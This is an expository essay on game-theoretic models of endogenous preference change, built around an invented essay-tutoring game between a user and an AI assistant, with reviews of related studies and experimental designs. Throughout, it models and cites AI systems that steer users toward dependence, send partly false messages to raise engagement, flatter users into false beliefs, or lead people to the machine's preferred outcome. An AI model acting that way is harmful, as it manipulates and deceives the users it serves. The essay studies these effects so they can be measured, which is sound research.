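# Endogenous preference change in game-theoretic models of human interaction with AI

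## How a game is solved when utilities are fixed

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties make choices that jointly determine what happens to each of them. *Game Theory*, a university textbook (Bonanno, 2015), traces the field to work by Ernst Zermelo in 1913 and John von Neumann in 1928. A standard model gives each party a ranking of the possible outcomes and keeps it fixed throughout the game. Endogenous preference change is a change in that ranking caused by something a party does during the game. Conversations with AI systems are a natural place to look for it, because a person's preferences may change while they use a chatbot, and the chatbot's operator may earn more from the new preferences than from the old ones.

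The ordinary theory has to come first, because every model of changing preferences borrows its parts.

### The parts of a game

Suppose a user wants to learn to write essays. The user can work alone or consult a conversational AI assistant. If consulted, the assistant can answer neutrally or steer the user, for instance by praising its own drafts and calling essay practice a waste of time. The user then either keeps the original goal, and the assistant tutors them, or switches goals, and the assistant writes everything.

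A *player* is anyone or anything whose choices the model represents, which here means the user and the assistant. A modeller can call an AI system a player without assuming that it wants anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, many theorists define utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable, so that the theory can cover a bee or a firm as well as a person. The assistant's utility might stand for the objective its developer trained it on, or for revenue.

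An *outcome* is a way the game can end, and a *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the player ranks higher. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the user starts with 2 for working alone, 3 for keeping the goal with a tutor and 0 for switching. The assistant gets 0 if the user works alone, 2 if the user keeps the goal and 5 if the user switches, minus 0.5 if it steers. If only the order matters, the utilities are ordinal, and 12, 300 and −7 would describe the user's ranking just as well. If the game involves chance, the sizes matter too, because they represent how the player ranks lotteries (gambles over outcomes). Comparing the user's 3 with the assistant's 5 is meaningless in both cases.

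In the example, successful steering changes the user's utilities to 1 for keeping the goal and 4 for switching. For now, we ignore this change and assume that the user's initial utilities stay fixed whatever the assistant does.

A *game tree* shows who moves when. Each branching point is a decision by one player, and each path ends in an outcome. The essay tree has five paths:

| Path | User | Assistant |
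|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 2 | 0 |
| Consult, neutral, keep | 3 | 2 |
| Consult, neutral, switch | 0 | 5 |
| Consult, steer, keep | 3 | 1.5 |
| Consult, steer, switch | 0 | 4.5 |

A *strategy* is a complete plan that specifies one choice for every point at which the player might have to move. The assistant has one such point, with two options, and so has two strategies. The user has three points (at the start, after a neutral answer, and after steering) with two options at each, which makes eight strategies. Four of the eight begin with working alone yet also specify what the user would do after consulting. Bonanno offers several defences of this redundancy, one of which is that a strategy can represent what the *other* player believes would happen. That reading matters here because the assistant must forecast the user's response to each of its two answers before it can choose between them.

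### Working back from the end

*Backward induction* solves a game tree by starting at the last decisions and working back to the first. The user decides last and gets 3 for keeping and 0 for switching, whether the assistant answered neutrally or steered, so the user keeps in both cases. The assistant therefore gets 2 for answering neutrally and 1.5 for steering, so it answers neutrally. At the start, the user gets 2 by working alone and 3 by consulting, so the user consults. The outcome is consult, neutral, keep, with payoffs of 3 for the user and 2 for the assistant.

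In this version, steering only lowers the assistant's payoff by 0.5. It would raise the payoff from 2 to 4.5 if the user then switched, but the user has no reason to. The assistant therefore answers neutrally because the user would not switch after being steered, even though the game never reaches that point.

The tree also assumes that the user can tell steering from a neutral answer. This assumption makes no difference with these utilities, because the user keeps the goal in either case.

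A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. To look for one, write the game as a table of strategies, known as its strategic or normal form:

| User's strategy | Assistant neutral | Assistant steers |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone (four strategies) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Consult, keep in both cases | 3, 2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Consult, keep after neutral, switch after steering | 3, 2 | 0, 4.5 |
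| Consult, switch after neutral, keep after steering | 0, 5 | 3, 1.5 |
| Consult, switch in both cases | 0, 5 | 0, 4.5 |

If the players do not randomise, the only Nash equilibrium is for the user to consult and keep in both cases and for the assistant to answer neutrally. In every other cell, at least one player would do better by switching strategy.

Allowing players to randomize adds some stranger equilibria. Suppose the user plans to keep the goal after a neutral answer but to switch with probability *q* after steering. Steering then gives the assistant an expected payoff of 1.5(1 − *q*) + 4.5*q*, or 1.5 + 3*q*, which is no more than the 2 it gets from staying neutral as long as *q* is at most 1/6. The assistant stays neutral, so the user never has to carry out the plan to switch, and the plan doesn't lower the user's payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though a user who actually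 faced steering would have no reason to switch.

*Subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such plans. A subgame consists of one decision and everything that follows it in the tree. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. After steering, keeping gives 3 and switching gives 0, so *q* must be zero. In finite games where every player sees all earlier moves, the subgame-perfect equilibria are exactly the solutions that backward induction finds.

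In the essay game the refinement only corrects a plan that is never used, but it can also change the outcome. In one of Bonanno's examples, a monopolist earning $5 million threatens a price war against a newcomer, who can earn $1 million elsewhere. A war leaves both firms with nothing, while sharing the market gives each $2 million. There is a Nash equilibrium in which the newcomer stays out because the monopolist plans to respond to entry with a war. But once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist prefers $2 million to nothing, so the threat is not credible and the subgame-perfect outcome is entry followed by sharing.

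### What the fixed-utility assumption buys

A fixed-utility analysis solves a game using one unchanging utility function per player. In *Credible Equilibria in Games with Utilities Changing During the Play*, Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler (1992) consider the assumption of constant preferences implausible on its face but very valuable in theory. They value it because it lets a theorist reduce a decision with many stages to a single stage, and so write a game tree as a table.

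Fixed utilities let us treat a player's whole plan as one choice made at the outset. Suppose that on Monday the user settles on "consult, and keep the goal whatever the assistant says". By Wednesday the assistant has replied and the user must act. The user may have learned something in between, but the plan already specifies what to do in each case, and the user's utilities have not changed. The choice that looked best on Monday therefore still looks best, and it makes no difference whether the user carries out the plan in person or leaves instructions with a friend.

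Collapsing the tree into a table has drawbacks, even with fixed utilities. Different trees can produce the same table, so an analyst who needs to know the order of play must go back to the tree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns. The table can also be enormous. *Game of Thought* (2026), which models question-and-answer with a language model as a game between a questioner and an opponent, notes that the questioner's list of complete strategies grows exponentially. Solvers therefore usually work with a more compact description. With it, the time needed to solve a two-player game of pure conflict in which neither player forgets their own past moves grows only polynomially with the size of the tree.

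Fixed utilities also provide a single standard for ranking outcomes. The user gets a payoff of 3 from consulting the assistant and 2 from working alone, so access to the assistant leaves the user better off. Switching ranks as the user's worst outcome both before and after the conversation. A designer can therefore use one set of payoffs to judge whether the assistant serves this user.

The solution still depends on how the players rank the outcomes. Bonanno separates a game from a *game-frame*, which has the players, moves and outcomes but no rankings. In his example, Amy offers her junior partner Beth either half of a $100,000 business or 30 per cent of it, and Beth can refuse and go to court, which would net her $20,000. If both care only about money, Beth accepts either offer, so Amy offers 30 per cent. If Beth would rather go to court than accept an unfair split, Amy offers half, even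 though the game-frame is the same. But in each version Beth has a single ranking, which Amy's offer does not change.

### Conversation with fixed types

Real dialogue has far more possible moves than "neutral" and "steer". *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (Aryan, 2025) defines a conversation game as a game tree in which each action is an utterance. Players may hold private information about themselves, they update their beliefs as they talk, and their payoffs depend on the outcome. Because there are too many possible utterances to analyze, Aryan suggests restricting players to likely ones or to broad approaches such as pressing for details. The two replies in the essay game are such broad approaches.

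*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to two language models talking to each other. "Steering" here means giving guidance to the models, not changing a user's preferences. A move is an instruction such as "use an assertive tone"; the model then writes the message, which is a chance event in the game tree. In the paper's meeting-scheduling game, each player has private valuations of the days of the week, and players receive payoffs only when the conversation ends. In debates scored 0 or 1, a player who replaced unguided replies with the solver's recommendations gained 0.106 on average. When both players followed the solver, a player could still gain 0.024 on average by deviating, so the recommendations were fairly close to an equilibrium. The method relies on the valuations staying fixed while the models talk.

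Game theorists usually model such private facts as a *type*, a characteristic that a player has from the start, that fixes the player's utilities, and that others may not know. In Aryan's interrogation game, the suspect is guilty or not guilty, and each type has its own utility function. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) models long collaborations as repeated games in which a player's type represents preferences about how to do the work and determines the player's whole payoff table. Talk can reveal a player's type in these models but cannot change it.

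Suppose some users in the essay game are learners, who get 3 for keeping and 0 for switching, while others only need an essay by Friday and get 1 for keeping and 4 for switching. The assistant cannot tell which kind of user it has. If a fraction *r* of users are of the second kind, a neutral answer brings the assistant 2(1 − *r*) + 5*r* on average. Steering brings it 0.5 less, whatever *r* is. So when types are fixed, the assistant never gains by steering, even though some users already have the utilities that steering is supposed to produce.

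Even when a user's utility function is fixed, messages can change the user's behaviour by changing what the user believes. Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, model an emotional-support chatbot that earns 1 whenever the user keeps talking. The user wants to continue only if the probability of needing support reaches some threshold. Suppose the initial probability is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, so the user leaves if there is no message. The chatbot's best policy is to report "you are in a bad state" whenever that is true, and also in three sevenths of the cases where it is false. A user who hears the message and knows the policy then puts the probability at exactly 0.5, and stays. Engagement rises from zero to 60 per cent, while the user's expected payoff is 0.35 with or without the messages.

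*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) also models influence on a user's beliefs, over many turns. A chatbot that picks its replies to validate the user can lead them into a firm false belief, even if they update by the rules of probability and suspect flattery.

*Cheap talk* is communication that does not directly reduce the sender's payoff and binds nobody. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the theory that such messages can carry information when the parties' interests are close enough, though in some equilibria they carry none. Steering in the essay game is not cheap talk, because it reduces the assistant's payoff by 0.5.

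In other models, the players change their moves while the payoff table stays fixed. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets up a table in which the user asks a vague or a detailed question and the model answers directly, asks for clarification, or answers and adds a question. A vague question with a direct answer is an equilibrium with payoffs of (1, 1), although another cell gives (3, 3). The paper's remedy is for the model to ask for clarification first, which lowers its own payoff in the short term but gives the user a reason to supply detail. The user's payoff rises from 1 to 3 because the players reach a better cell.

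Utilities can be fixed even when a user acts inconsistently. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models each user as a rational system that decides whether to engage and an impulsive one that decides for how long. For example, a listener at work wants calm music but lingers over a favourite singer, and an algorithm that maximises engagement treats the lingering as reward. Users who plan far enough ahead can steer the algorithm towards what they want by refusing tempting items, while the rest get what the algorithm favours. Users' interests stay fixed for the whole session, and the conflict between their two systems exists before the algorithm's first recommendation.

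### Exogenous and endogenous change

In Shirali's model, the same listener can come back in the evening, to relax, with a different type. That change happens between sessions, and the algorithm does not cause it. Economists call preference change *exogenous* if it depends on time alone, and *endogenous* if it results from the actions of the decision-maker or other players. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler credit Maurice Allais, in 1947, with probably the first modern treatment of exogenous change, and trace the study of endogenous change to papers by Schoeffler in 1952 and John Harsanyi in 1953. Their examples include a taste for junk food that fades with age, and a curious visitor to a cult's ceremony who may leave as a convert, despite disliking that prospect beforehand.

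If the user in the essay game loses interest in writing when the exam season ends, regardless of what the assistant does, the change is exogenous. A modeller can represent it by giving the user a different utility function at each date. The players may time their moves around the change, but they can't cause or prevent it. If the user loses interest because the assistant steered, the change is endogenous, and the later utility function depends on the path taken through the tree. The assistant lost 0.5 for no benefit under fixed utilities, but it may gain something in return when utilities can change, so the same tree needs to be solved again.

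Preferences can change endogenously without a second party or any manipulation. A user who works alone every evening may come to enjoy writing for its own sake, and that change also results from moves in the game.

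## Telling a changed preference from a changed belief, situation or report

A user asks an assistant for writing lessons and, an hour later, asks it to write the essay. The user's preferences may have changed. But the user may instead have come to believe that the essay no longer counts towards the grade, or may have wanted a finished essay all along and worded the first request poorly. A modeller who represents either of the last two cases as a new utility function will make wrong predictions, for example about what the user will do if the belief about the grade is false and someone corrects it.

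### The single-utility test

The modeller first tests whether one utility function over complete histories can account for the player's choices and plans at every decision point. A complete history is everything that happens along one path through the game tree, so "consult, steer, switch" and "consult, neutral, switch" are different histories even if they end with the same essay. If one function works, fixed utilities suffice.

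Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler supply a notation for this. They divide each player into *selves*, one for each decision point, and give every self its own utility function over the endpoints of the tree. Write *h*ⱼ(*z*) for the utility that self *j* attaches to history *z*. The player passes the test if there is a single function *u* such that, for every self and every history that self can still reach,

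*h*ⱼ(*z*) = *a*ⱼ*u*(*z*) + *b*ⱼ, with *a*ⱼ > 0.

The selves may use different scales, but they must rank the remaining histories, and lotteries over them, in the same way. If the player moves first, the first self can reach every history, so we only need to compare each later self with the first.

The user's preference changes in the essay game. Successful steering changes the user's utilities for the two histories that follow it, keep and switch, from 3 and 0 to 1 and 4. The user therefore ranks keep above switch before the steering and below it afterwards, and no single utility function can represent both rankings.

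Now suppose that, from the start, the user gives 1 to keeping and 4 to switching after steering, and still gives 3 to keeping and 0 to switching after a neutral answer. What this user likes depends on what the assistant says, but the user's earlier and later rankings agree, so one utility function covers all five histories. By backward induction, the user switches after steering, which makes steering worth 4.5 to the assistant instead of 2, and the user consults and gets 4. A user whose utilities change, and who does not expect the change, would make the same moves, so the transcript can't distinguish the two users. They differ in how they would have ranked the outcome beforehand, which is why the test covers plans as well as choices.

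One sign of disagreement between selves is a willingness to pay to restrict one's own later choices. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens and survive. A person whose utility function stays the same gains nothing from such a restriction unless someone else can see it. The monopolist of the previous section, for example, has fixed utilities but would gain from a *visible* commitment to a price war. A good test would therefore be to offer chatbot users a paid setting that blocks finished drafts and that the assistant cannot detect. A user who pays for it probably expects to disagree with their later self, but a user who declines may just not foresee the change.

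### The music course and the savings plan

Two one-person games from Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler illustrate the test. In one, a person who cannot stand modern music can stay at home or take a course in it, and after the course can stay at home or listen to the music. The person expects the course to teach them to love the music, and already ranks "take the course, then listen" above the alternatives. The later self agrees, so the game reduces to an ordinary choice among three histories, and the person takes the course and listens.

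The model doesn't specify the utility that someone who has taken the course assigns to never having taken it. The question hardly makes sense, and the omission is harmless because the later self can no longer reach that history.

The other game has the same tree. A young person can spend money on holidays now or save it. In old age, they can spend the savings on travel or on a home for the aged. The young self ranks saving and then travelling first, holidays now second, and saving for the home last. The old self much prefers the home to travel and assigns it a utility of 100. The two selves rank the same two histories in opposite orders, so no single utility function can represent both selves' preferences.

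According to the paper, people argue "again and again" that the young self ought to save, because 100 is such a large number. The paper calls this reasoning totally wrong, because if the young self cared about the old self, the young self's utilities would already reflect it. Since the young self knows that the savings would go to the home, the solution is to spend now. For readers who remain unconvinced, the paper relabels the moves so that "save" becomes "consume heroin" and the later self is an addict. The numbers are the same, but the advice to cooperate with the later self loses its appeal.

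A chatbot user could be in either position. Someone who starts talking to a language tutor hoping to learn to enjoy conversation in Spanish is like the person taking the music course. Someone who would be dismayed to learn on Monday that they will want ready-made essays by Friday is closer to the young saver.

In this framework, the later self's utilities are the ones the player expects at the start, and that expectation may be wrong. The modeller therefore needs both the expected utilities, to explain the player's plan, and the actual later utilities, to tell whether the player's preferences changed.

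### Stigler and Becker's case for stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, also discussed music and heroin, and drew a much broader conclusion, that economists can usefully treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They argued that apparent changes of taste come from changes in prices and incomes, broadly defined.

They separate the goods people buy from the things people ultimately want, which people produce for themselves from goods, time and skill. In the music example, a person has a fixed utility function *U*(*M*, *Z*), where *M* is music appreciation and *Z* is everything else. Appreciation depends on hours of listening and on a stock of musical skill, which grows with past listening. A practised listener therefore gets more appreciation from each hour. Because each unit of appreciation now takes less listening time, the person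 consumes more of it, even though *U* is unchanged.

Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the user's capacity to produce euphoria, which is what the user wants. If the demand for euphoria responds little enough to its cost, the person takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. Advertising also fits the scheme, because it can make a household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that each unit of a product yields more of what the household wants. Stigler and Becker were opposing John Kenneth Galbraith, who held that advertising creates wants.

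The same explanation applies to the essay writer. Suppose that throughout the year the user wants both good essays and the ability to write them. After a month of ready-made drafts, the user is better at prompting but out of practice at writing, so an hour of practice now achieves less. The assistant's praise for its own drafts acts as advertising. The user now chooses drafts over practice, and a single utility function over complete histories accounts for the switch because past practice is part of the history.

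Stigler and Becker write that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof", and they concede that anyone can think of behaviour it cannot yet explain. They want readers to judge it by how useful its predictions are, and some of those predictions could fail. Behaviour that stays the same while prices and incomes change "might contradict" the approach. Their model also links harmful addictions to demand that is insensitive to price and beneficial ones to demand that is sensitive to it, and economists can estimate price sensitivity separately.

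The undetectable lock offers another test of the theory. In Stigler and Becker's model, a heroin user who accurately foresees the consequences is better off with access to the drug than without it. Such a person should never pay to restrict their own later choices, so evidence that people do this in private counts against stable tastes. A change in choices while prices, information and skills stayed the same would also count against them. A defender can always explain such evidence by adding another hidden stock of skill or another hidden want. But without independent evidence for each addition, the stable-taste account becomes as unconstrained as the appeals to changing taste that Stigler and Becker set out to replace.

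*Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* compares models that differ in what they allow to change. The most restrictive lets only the agent's information change. Jeffrey conditioning also lets prior beliefs change but keeps fundamental desires fixed. Generalized conditioning lets those desires change too. It seems sensible to try the models in that order and to assume a change in desires only if the first two fail.

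### New information, clearer wishes and polite answers

Suppose the assistant tells a user that the exam will contain no essay questions, and the user stops practising essays. The user still wants to pass but now thinks essay questions are less likely. The obvious way to check this explanation is to retract the information. If the information was false and the user starts practising again after learning this, a fixed utility function explains both decisions.

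In the essay game, it is unclear whether steering changes the user's preferences or beliefs. Telling the user that "essay practice is a waste of time" could be an attempt to change what they value, or a false claim about whether practice works. A modeller can test this by showing the user good evidence that practice works. If the user accepts the evidence and still wants the draft, a changed preference becomes more plausible. The user may also have come to trust the assistant's judgement over the teacher's without learning any particular fact. That is a change in prior beliefs, and correcting one claim may not undo it.

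Some preference changes involve no mistaken belief that could be corrected. *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) represents each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which matter to the agent at a given time. The agent's preference changes when different dimensions start to matter. Suppose the assistant mentions in every reply how many hours a draft would save. The user already knew this, but now cares more about saving those hours than about learning to write. If the user would have rejected this weighting at the start, the single-utility test fails even though the user's beliefs haven't changed.

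A *clarified wish* changes the wording of a request but not the preference behind it. Suppose a user asks for "help with my essay", the assistant asks whether the aim is to learn or to hand something in, and the user replies that it is due on Friday. The stated goal is now more specific, but the user's ranking may be unchanged, like that of the deadline user in the previous section, who gave 4 to switching from the start. A researcher can check this by describing both outcomes in full to users before they use the assistant and letting them choose.

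Users may also say things they don't mean, to end an argument or just to be agreeable. A user might tell the assistant "you're right, practice is pointless" and then write a practice essay. That statement is cheap talk. A private choice with real consequences, such as booking a writing class without telling the assistant, is better evidence. Studies of chatbot users that rely on self-reports call for the same caution.

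### Utilities that depend on beliefs

People sometimes care directly about what others believe or expect. Game theorists model this with *psychological games*, in which utility depends on beliefs as well as on moves. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, Abi takes a taxi and feels guilty if she tips less than she thinks the driver expects. If she starts with wealth *w*, tips *m* and believes that the driver expects μ, her utility is

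*w* − *m* − 2 max{μ − *m*, 0}.

For each dollar she tips below μ, she gains one unit of utility from the money and loses two to guilt, so she tips exactly μ. If she hears that drivers expect $5 rather than $2, she tips $3 more, but her utility function doesn't change.

Another player's move can have the same effect. Suppose Ann decides whether to trust Bob and, if she does, Bob either shares the proceeds or grabs them. Sharing gives him 2 and grabbing gives him 4 − 5β, where β is his estimate of the probability Ann assigned to his sharing. If β is 0.2, grabbing gives him 3, so he prefers to grab. But trusting Bob is worthwhile for Ann only if she thinks the probability that he will share is at least 0.5. If Bob realizes this when she trusts him, β rises to at least 0.5, grabbing gives him at most 1.5, and he shares. Ann's move has reversed his ranking of the two actions by changing only his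 beliefs.

Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019) separate the belief from the trait more explicitly in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*. Bob can take $4 or split it evenly with Ann, who has no move. His guilt trait θ measures how many dollars he would give up to spare her a dollar of disappointment, and β is now the probability he thinks she assigns to his sharing. He therefore thinks she expects 2β dollars. Taking everything gives him a utility of 4 − 2θβ and sharing gives him 2, so he shares when θβ ≥ 1. His choice shows only whether θβ reaches 1. Without measuring β separately, an observer who sees him stop sharing cannot tell whether he has become less prone to guilt or has come to think that Ann expects less.

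The user in our example may feel bad about handing in a machine-written essay because the teacher expects original work. The assistant remarks that teachers now assume everyone uses AI. The user then hands in the draft without feeling bad, though the user's sensitivity to disappointing people (θ) may not have changed. A modeller could ask what the user thinks the teacher expects, have the teacher state the real expectation, and see whether the reluctance returns.

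Psychological games complicate the single-utility test, because a function of the history and the beliefs describes Abi and Bob, but no function of the history alone does. A belief-dependent function is therefore worth trying before concluding that preferences have changed. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call payoffs at the end of a psychological game endogenous because they depend on beliefs about play that the solution has to explain. But the function that turns histories and beliefs into payoffs is fixed, so the term doesn't imply that preferences change. A broken plan doesn't prove that preferences have changed either, since Battigalli and colleagues note that belief-dependent utilities can lead players to depart from their own plans.

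### Adapting to an AI while costs stay fixed

A person may also behave differently because the other player's behavior has changed. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), participants recruited online moved a cursor to keep a circle as small as possible. The circle's size represented the participant's cost, which depended on the cursor's position and on a hidden action by an AI. The researchers kept both players' cost functions fixed and varied only how fast the AI adjusted its action to lower its own cost.

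They chose the costs so that two equilibria would lie far apart. On each axis of the screen, which ran from −1 to 1, the participant's action was −0.25 at the Nash equilibrium and +0.25 at the *human-led Stackelberg equilibrium*. A Stackelberg leader chooses the action that is best after the follower responds to it, whereas a player at a Nash equilibrium takes the other's action as given.

The AI adapted at one of five rates (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1). At 0 it kept playing its Nash action, and at 1 it switched immediately to its best reply. Each participant played four 25-second trials per rate, with the rates in random order, and 30 people took part in each version of the game. In the main version, median actions over the last five seconds of each trial were near the Nash equilibrium at a rate of 0.001, near zero at 0.01 and near the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1. The participants' costs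 in the game fell as the rate rose across these three values.

The participants seem to have learned by trial and error how the AI would react. The researchers got the same shift in a simulation in which the "human" tries a small move in each direction and favours whichever gives the better outcome after the AI has reacted. The AI's reaction affects these outcomes much more when the AI is fast than when it is slow.

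The display also affected what participants did. Another 30 people saw a small heat map of the costs around their cursor, and they acted closer to the Nash equilibrium overall. The map showed what each nearby position would cost if the AI stood still, so it pointed towards the Nash action. Neither the AI's speed nor the display changed anyone's cost function, but an observer who saw only the cursor positions might well have inferred that what people wanted had changed.

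Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had found the same shift with 20 people and seven adaptation rates. At the slowest rate, the actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg equilibrium but not from the Nash equilibrium, and at the fastest rate the reverse was true. In a further experiment with 20 new participants, the machine responded to the human's action *h* with *Lh*, and adjusted the slope *L* from one pair of trials to the next to reduce its own cost. Play moved towards the point that was best for the machine, which left the humans worse off, even though they went on responding well to the costs they faced. An AI can evidently lead people to the outcome it is built to reach without changing their preferences.

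These games had assigned costs and were played with a mouse, so they show that such adaptation can happen, but not how much of it happens in conversation. In a conversation, a user who wants tutoring might stop asking for hints after the assistant answers every request with a finished paragraph. If the user starts asking again as soon as they get an assistant that gives hints, they had adapted to the first assistant.

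A changing reward function in a model can represent changing beliefs rather than changing preferences. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, the human's reward function changes at random over time to represent the human's evolving expectations of what the robot can do.

### The revealed-preference objection

Some economists hold that talk of preferences is meaningless unless it is derived from observed choices. On that view, a model with changing utilities has a basic problem, because nobody can observe today a choice that a person will make in 20 years. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler consider this a serious criticism and give a three-part reply.

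They point out that the objection would rule out most of game theory, because hardly any of its applications rest on measured utilities. They then apply the same objection to revealed preference. Observers see choices one at a time, and a person cannot undo a choice. Someone who picks A over B and later B over C might not have shown the same ranking had the choices come in another order. Finally, they argue that people work out their priorities by introspection, and that introspection about the future is no harder in principle than introspection about the present. Someone who wonders what they will want in old age can look at how old people live and what makes old people happy, and combine that with what they know about themselves.

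The reply shows that a later self's utilities are meaningful, but it is less help in estimating them. Introspection is unreliable when someone has just spent an hour with an assistant that gains from a particular answer. Chatbots are easier to study than the savings example in one respect, because the "future" self may be no more than an hour away and researchers can observe its choices.

### When asking creates the preference

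The worry about the order of choices raises a more radical possibility, that the person had no settled ranking until someone asked. *Type Indeterminacy* models preferences this way, using the mathematics of quantum mechanics as a general tool for predicting choices that depend on context. In the model, a player's type is indeterminate until the player acts, and acting makes it more definite.

*TI-games I* (Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky, 2008) extends the idea to games. A player's state is a set of *amplitudes*, one for each possible type, and the square of each amplitude is the probability of that type. In one example, the probabilities are 0.7 for a type that always cooperates, 0.2 for one that cooperates if it expects cooperation, and 0.1 for one that always defects. Facing a partner who will probably cooperate, the player cooperates with probability 0.9. After cooperating, the player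 is a mixture of only the first two types. In a single round of simultaneous moves, the model makes the same predictions as an ordinary game in which each player has a fixed type known only to that player.

The predictions can differ once there is an earlier stage. Suppose that before the main game, the player meets a third party and can either promise to cooperate or decline to promise. The promise is cheap talk, and the player's partner in the main game never hears about it. In the standard theory, this meeting makes no difference because it changes neither the payoffs nor what the partner knows.

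In the type-indeterminacy model, asking a player for a promise can change the probability that the player later defects. The player has a "sincere" side, which promises only if it expects the other person to cooperate, and an "opportunistic" side, which always promises. Either side may defect in the main game, with amplitudes *a* and *b*. If nobody asks for a promise, the amplitudes are added before squaring, and the probability of defection is (*a* + *b*)². If the player is first asked for a promise to a third party who obviously won't cooperate, the sincere side declines and the opportunistic side promises. The answer separates the two sides, so the amplitudes are squared before they are added, and the probability is *a*² + *b*².

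With invented amplitudes of 0.2 and 0.3, the meeting cuts the probability of defection from 25 to 13 per cent. With amplitudes of −0.2 and 0.3, it raises the probability from 1 to 13 per cent. If the third party is sure to cooperate, the meeting has no effect, because both sides promise and the answer doesn't distinguish between them.

*Endogenous preferences in games with Type-Indeterminate Players* (Lambert-Mogiliansky, 2010) gives an example whose predictions no equilibrium of the corresponding classical game can reproduce. In *Games with Type Indeterminate Players* (Lambert-Mogiliansky and Martinez-Martinez), preferences evolve at random with the players' actions, so they are endogenous to the interaction. All this work is theoretical, and Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky stress that theirs is exploratory.

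A question may create a preference, whether or not we use the quantum formalism to describe it. An assistant that asks "Do you want to learn this, or just get it done?" may be asking a user who has never considered the matter, and the answer may then guide the rest of the conversation. Saying that this user's preference had changed would be misleading, because the user had no earlier ranking. A researcher can look for the effect by leaving the question out for a random half of users. A difference in later choices would show that the question matters, though it might have affected those choices by drawing attention to the time saved rather than by creating a preference.

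Each test in the table assumes that the researcher holds everything else as steady as possible. Several explanations may apply to the same user.

| Observation | Candidate explanation | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| User drops lessons after hearing that practice doesn't help | Changed belief | Present good evidence that practice helps and see whether the user returns |
| User first asks for "help", then for a finished essay | Clarified wish | Describe both outcomes in full before the conversation and let the user choose |
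| User agrees with the assistant that practice is pointless | Report meant to please | Offer a choice with real consequences that the assistant cannot see |
| User no longer minds handing in a machine-written draft | Utility that depends on beliefs | Ask what the user thinks the teacher expects, correct it, and see whether the reluctance returns |
| User stops asking for hints | Adaptation to the assistant | Switch to an assistant that responds to such requests with hints |
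| User writes less after months of using drafts | Stable tastes with rusty skills | Restore the skill, or make practice cheaper, and see whether the user writes more |
| User's choices differ after a question about goals | Preference created by asking | Omit or reorder the question at random |
| User wants the draft even after these checks | Changed preference | Compare how the user ranks the same complete histories before and after; beforehand, offer a lock that the assistant cannot detect |

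## Measuring whether a conversation has changed what a user wants

To solve the essay game with changing utilities, a modeller also needs the probability *p* that steering replaces the user's starting utilities (3 for keeping the goal, 0 for switching) with the later ones (1 and 4). The modeller can't estimate *p* from a transcript, because a user who switches may fit any of the other explanations in the table above. An experiment can separate these explanations if the researcher plans for each one before the first conversation starts.

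### Baseline and random assignment

The researcher first describes both outcomes in full to every user: an essay the user writes with a tutor's help, and a finished essay the assistant writes. Each user says which they want and then makes a real choice, such as spending a $10 credit on tutoring or on drafts. A user who picks the drafts at this stage and later asks for a finished essay has clarified a wish they already had.

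Rahman, Sadek and Desai note in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) that earlier research found people's reported values can shift merely because someone asks about them. A researcher can check for this by skipping the baseline questions for a random half of users.

The second step is to assign users at random to an assistant that steers or to one that answers neutrally. If users picked their own assistant, those with a deadline might choose the one that offers drafts, and the researcher would mistake their fixed type for an effect of steering. Self-selection can matter a good deal. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned the partner at random. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's.

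Random assignment also lets a researcher vary how strongly the assistant steers the user. The simplest way is to rewrite the assistant's instructions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead added a fixed pattern, multiplied by a number between −1 and +1, to the model's internal activations. Higher numbers made the model warmer and more eager for a relationship. This gave them five "doses" of the same behaviour, which participants could not easily override by telling the model to act differently.

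### Drift, and the need for a group without AI

People's goals change over months whether or not they use a chatbot. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists personal development, ageing, and changes in personality and circumstances among the reasons. A student who wants to write well in September may no longer want to by January because they have changed course, found a job or grown tired of essays. A researcher who only compares each user's goals before and after using the assistant will attribute all of these changes to the assistant.

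People's stated preferences can also shift within a single session. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people reported their preferred level of defence spending before and after talking to one of three chatbots. Support for spending fell by 0.444 on average with the chatbot meant to lower it, rose by 0.181 with the one meant to raise it, and fell by 0.252 with a neutral one. Relative to the neutral group, the first chatbot lowered support by only 0.19 and the second raised it by 0.43, so the second appears more influential even though the first had the larger raw change.

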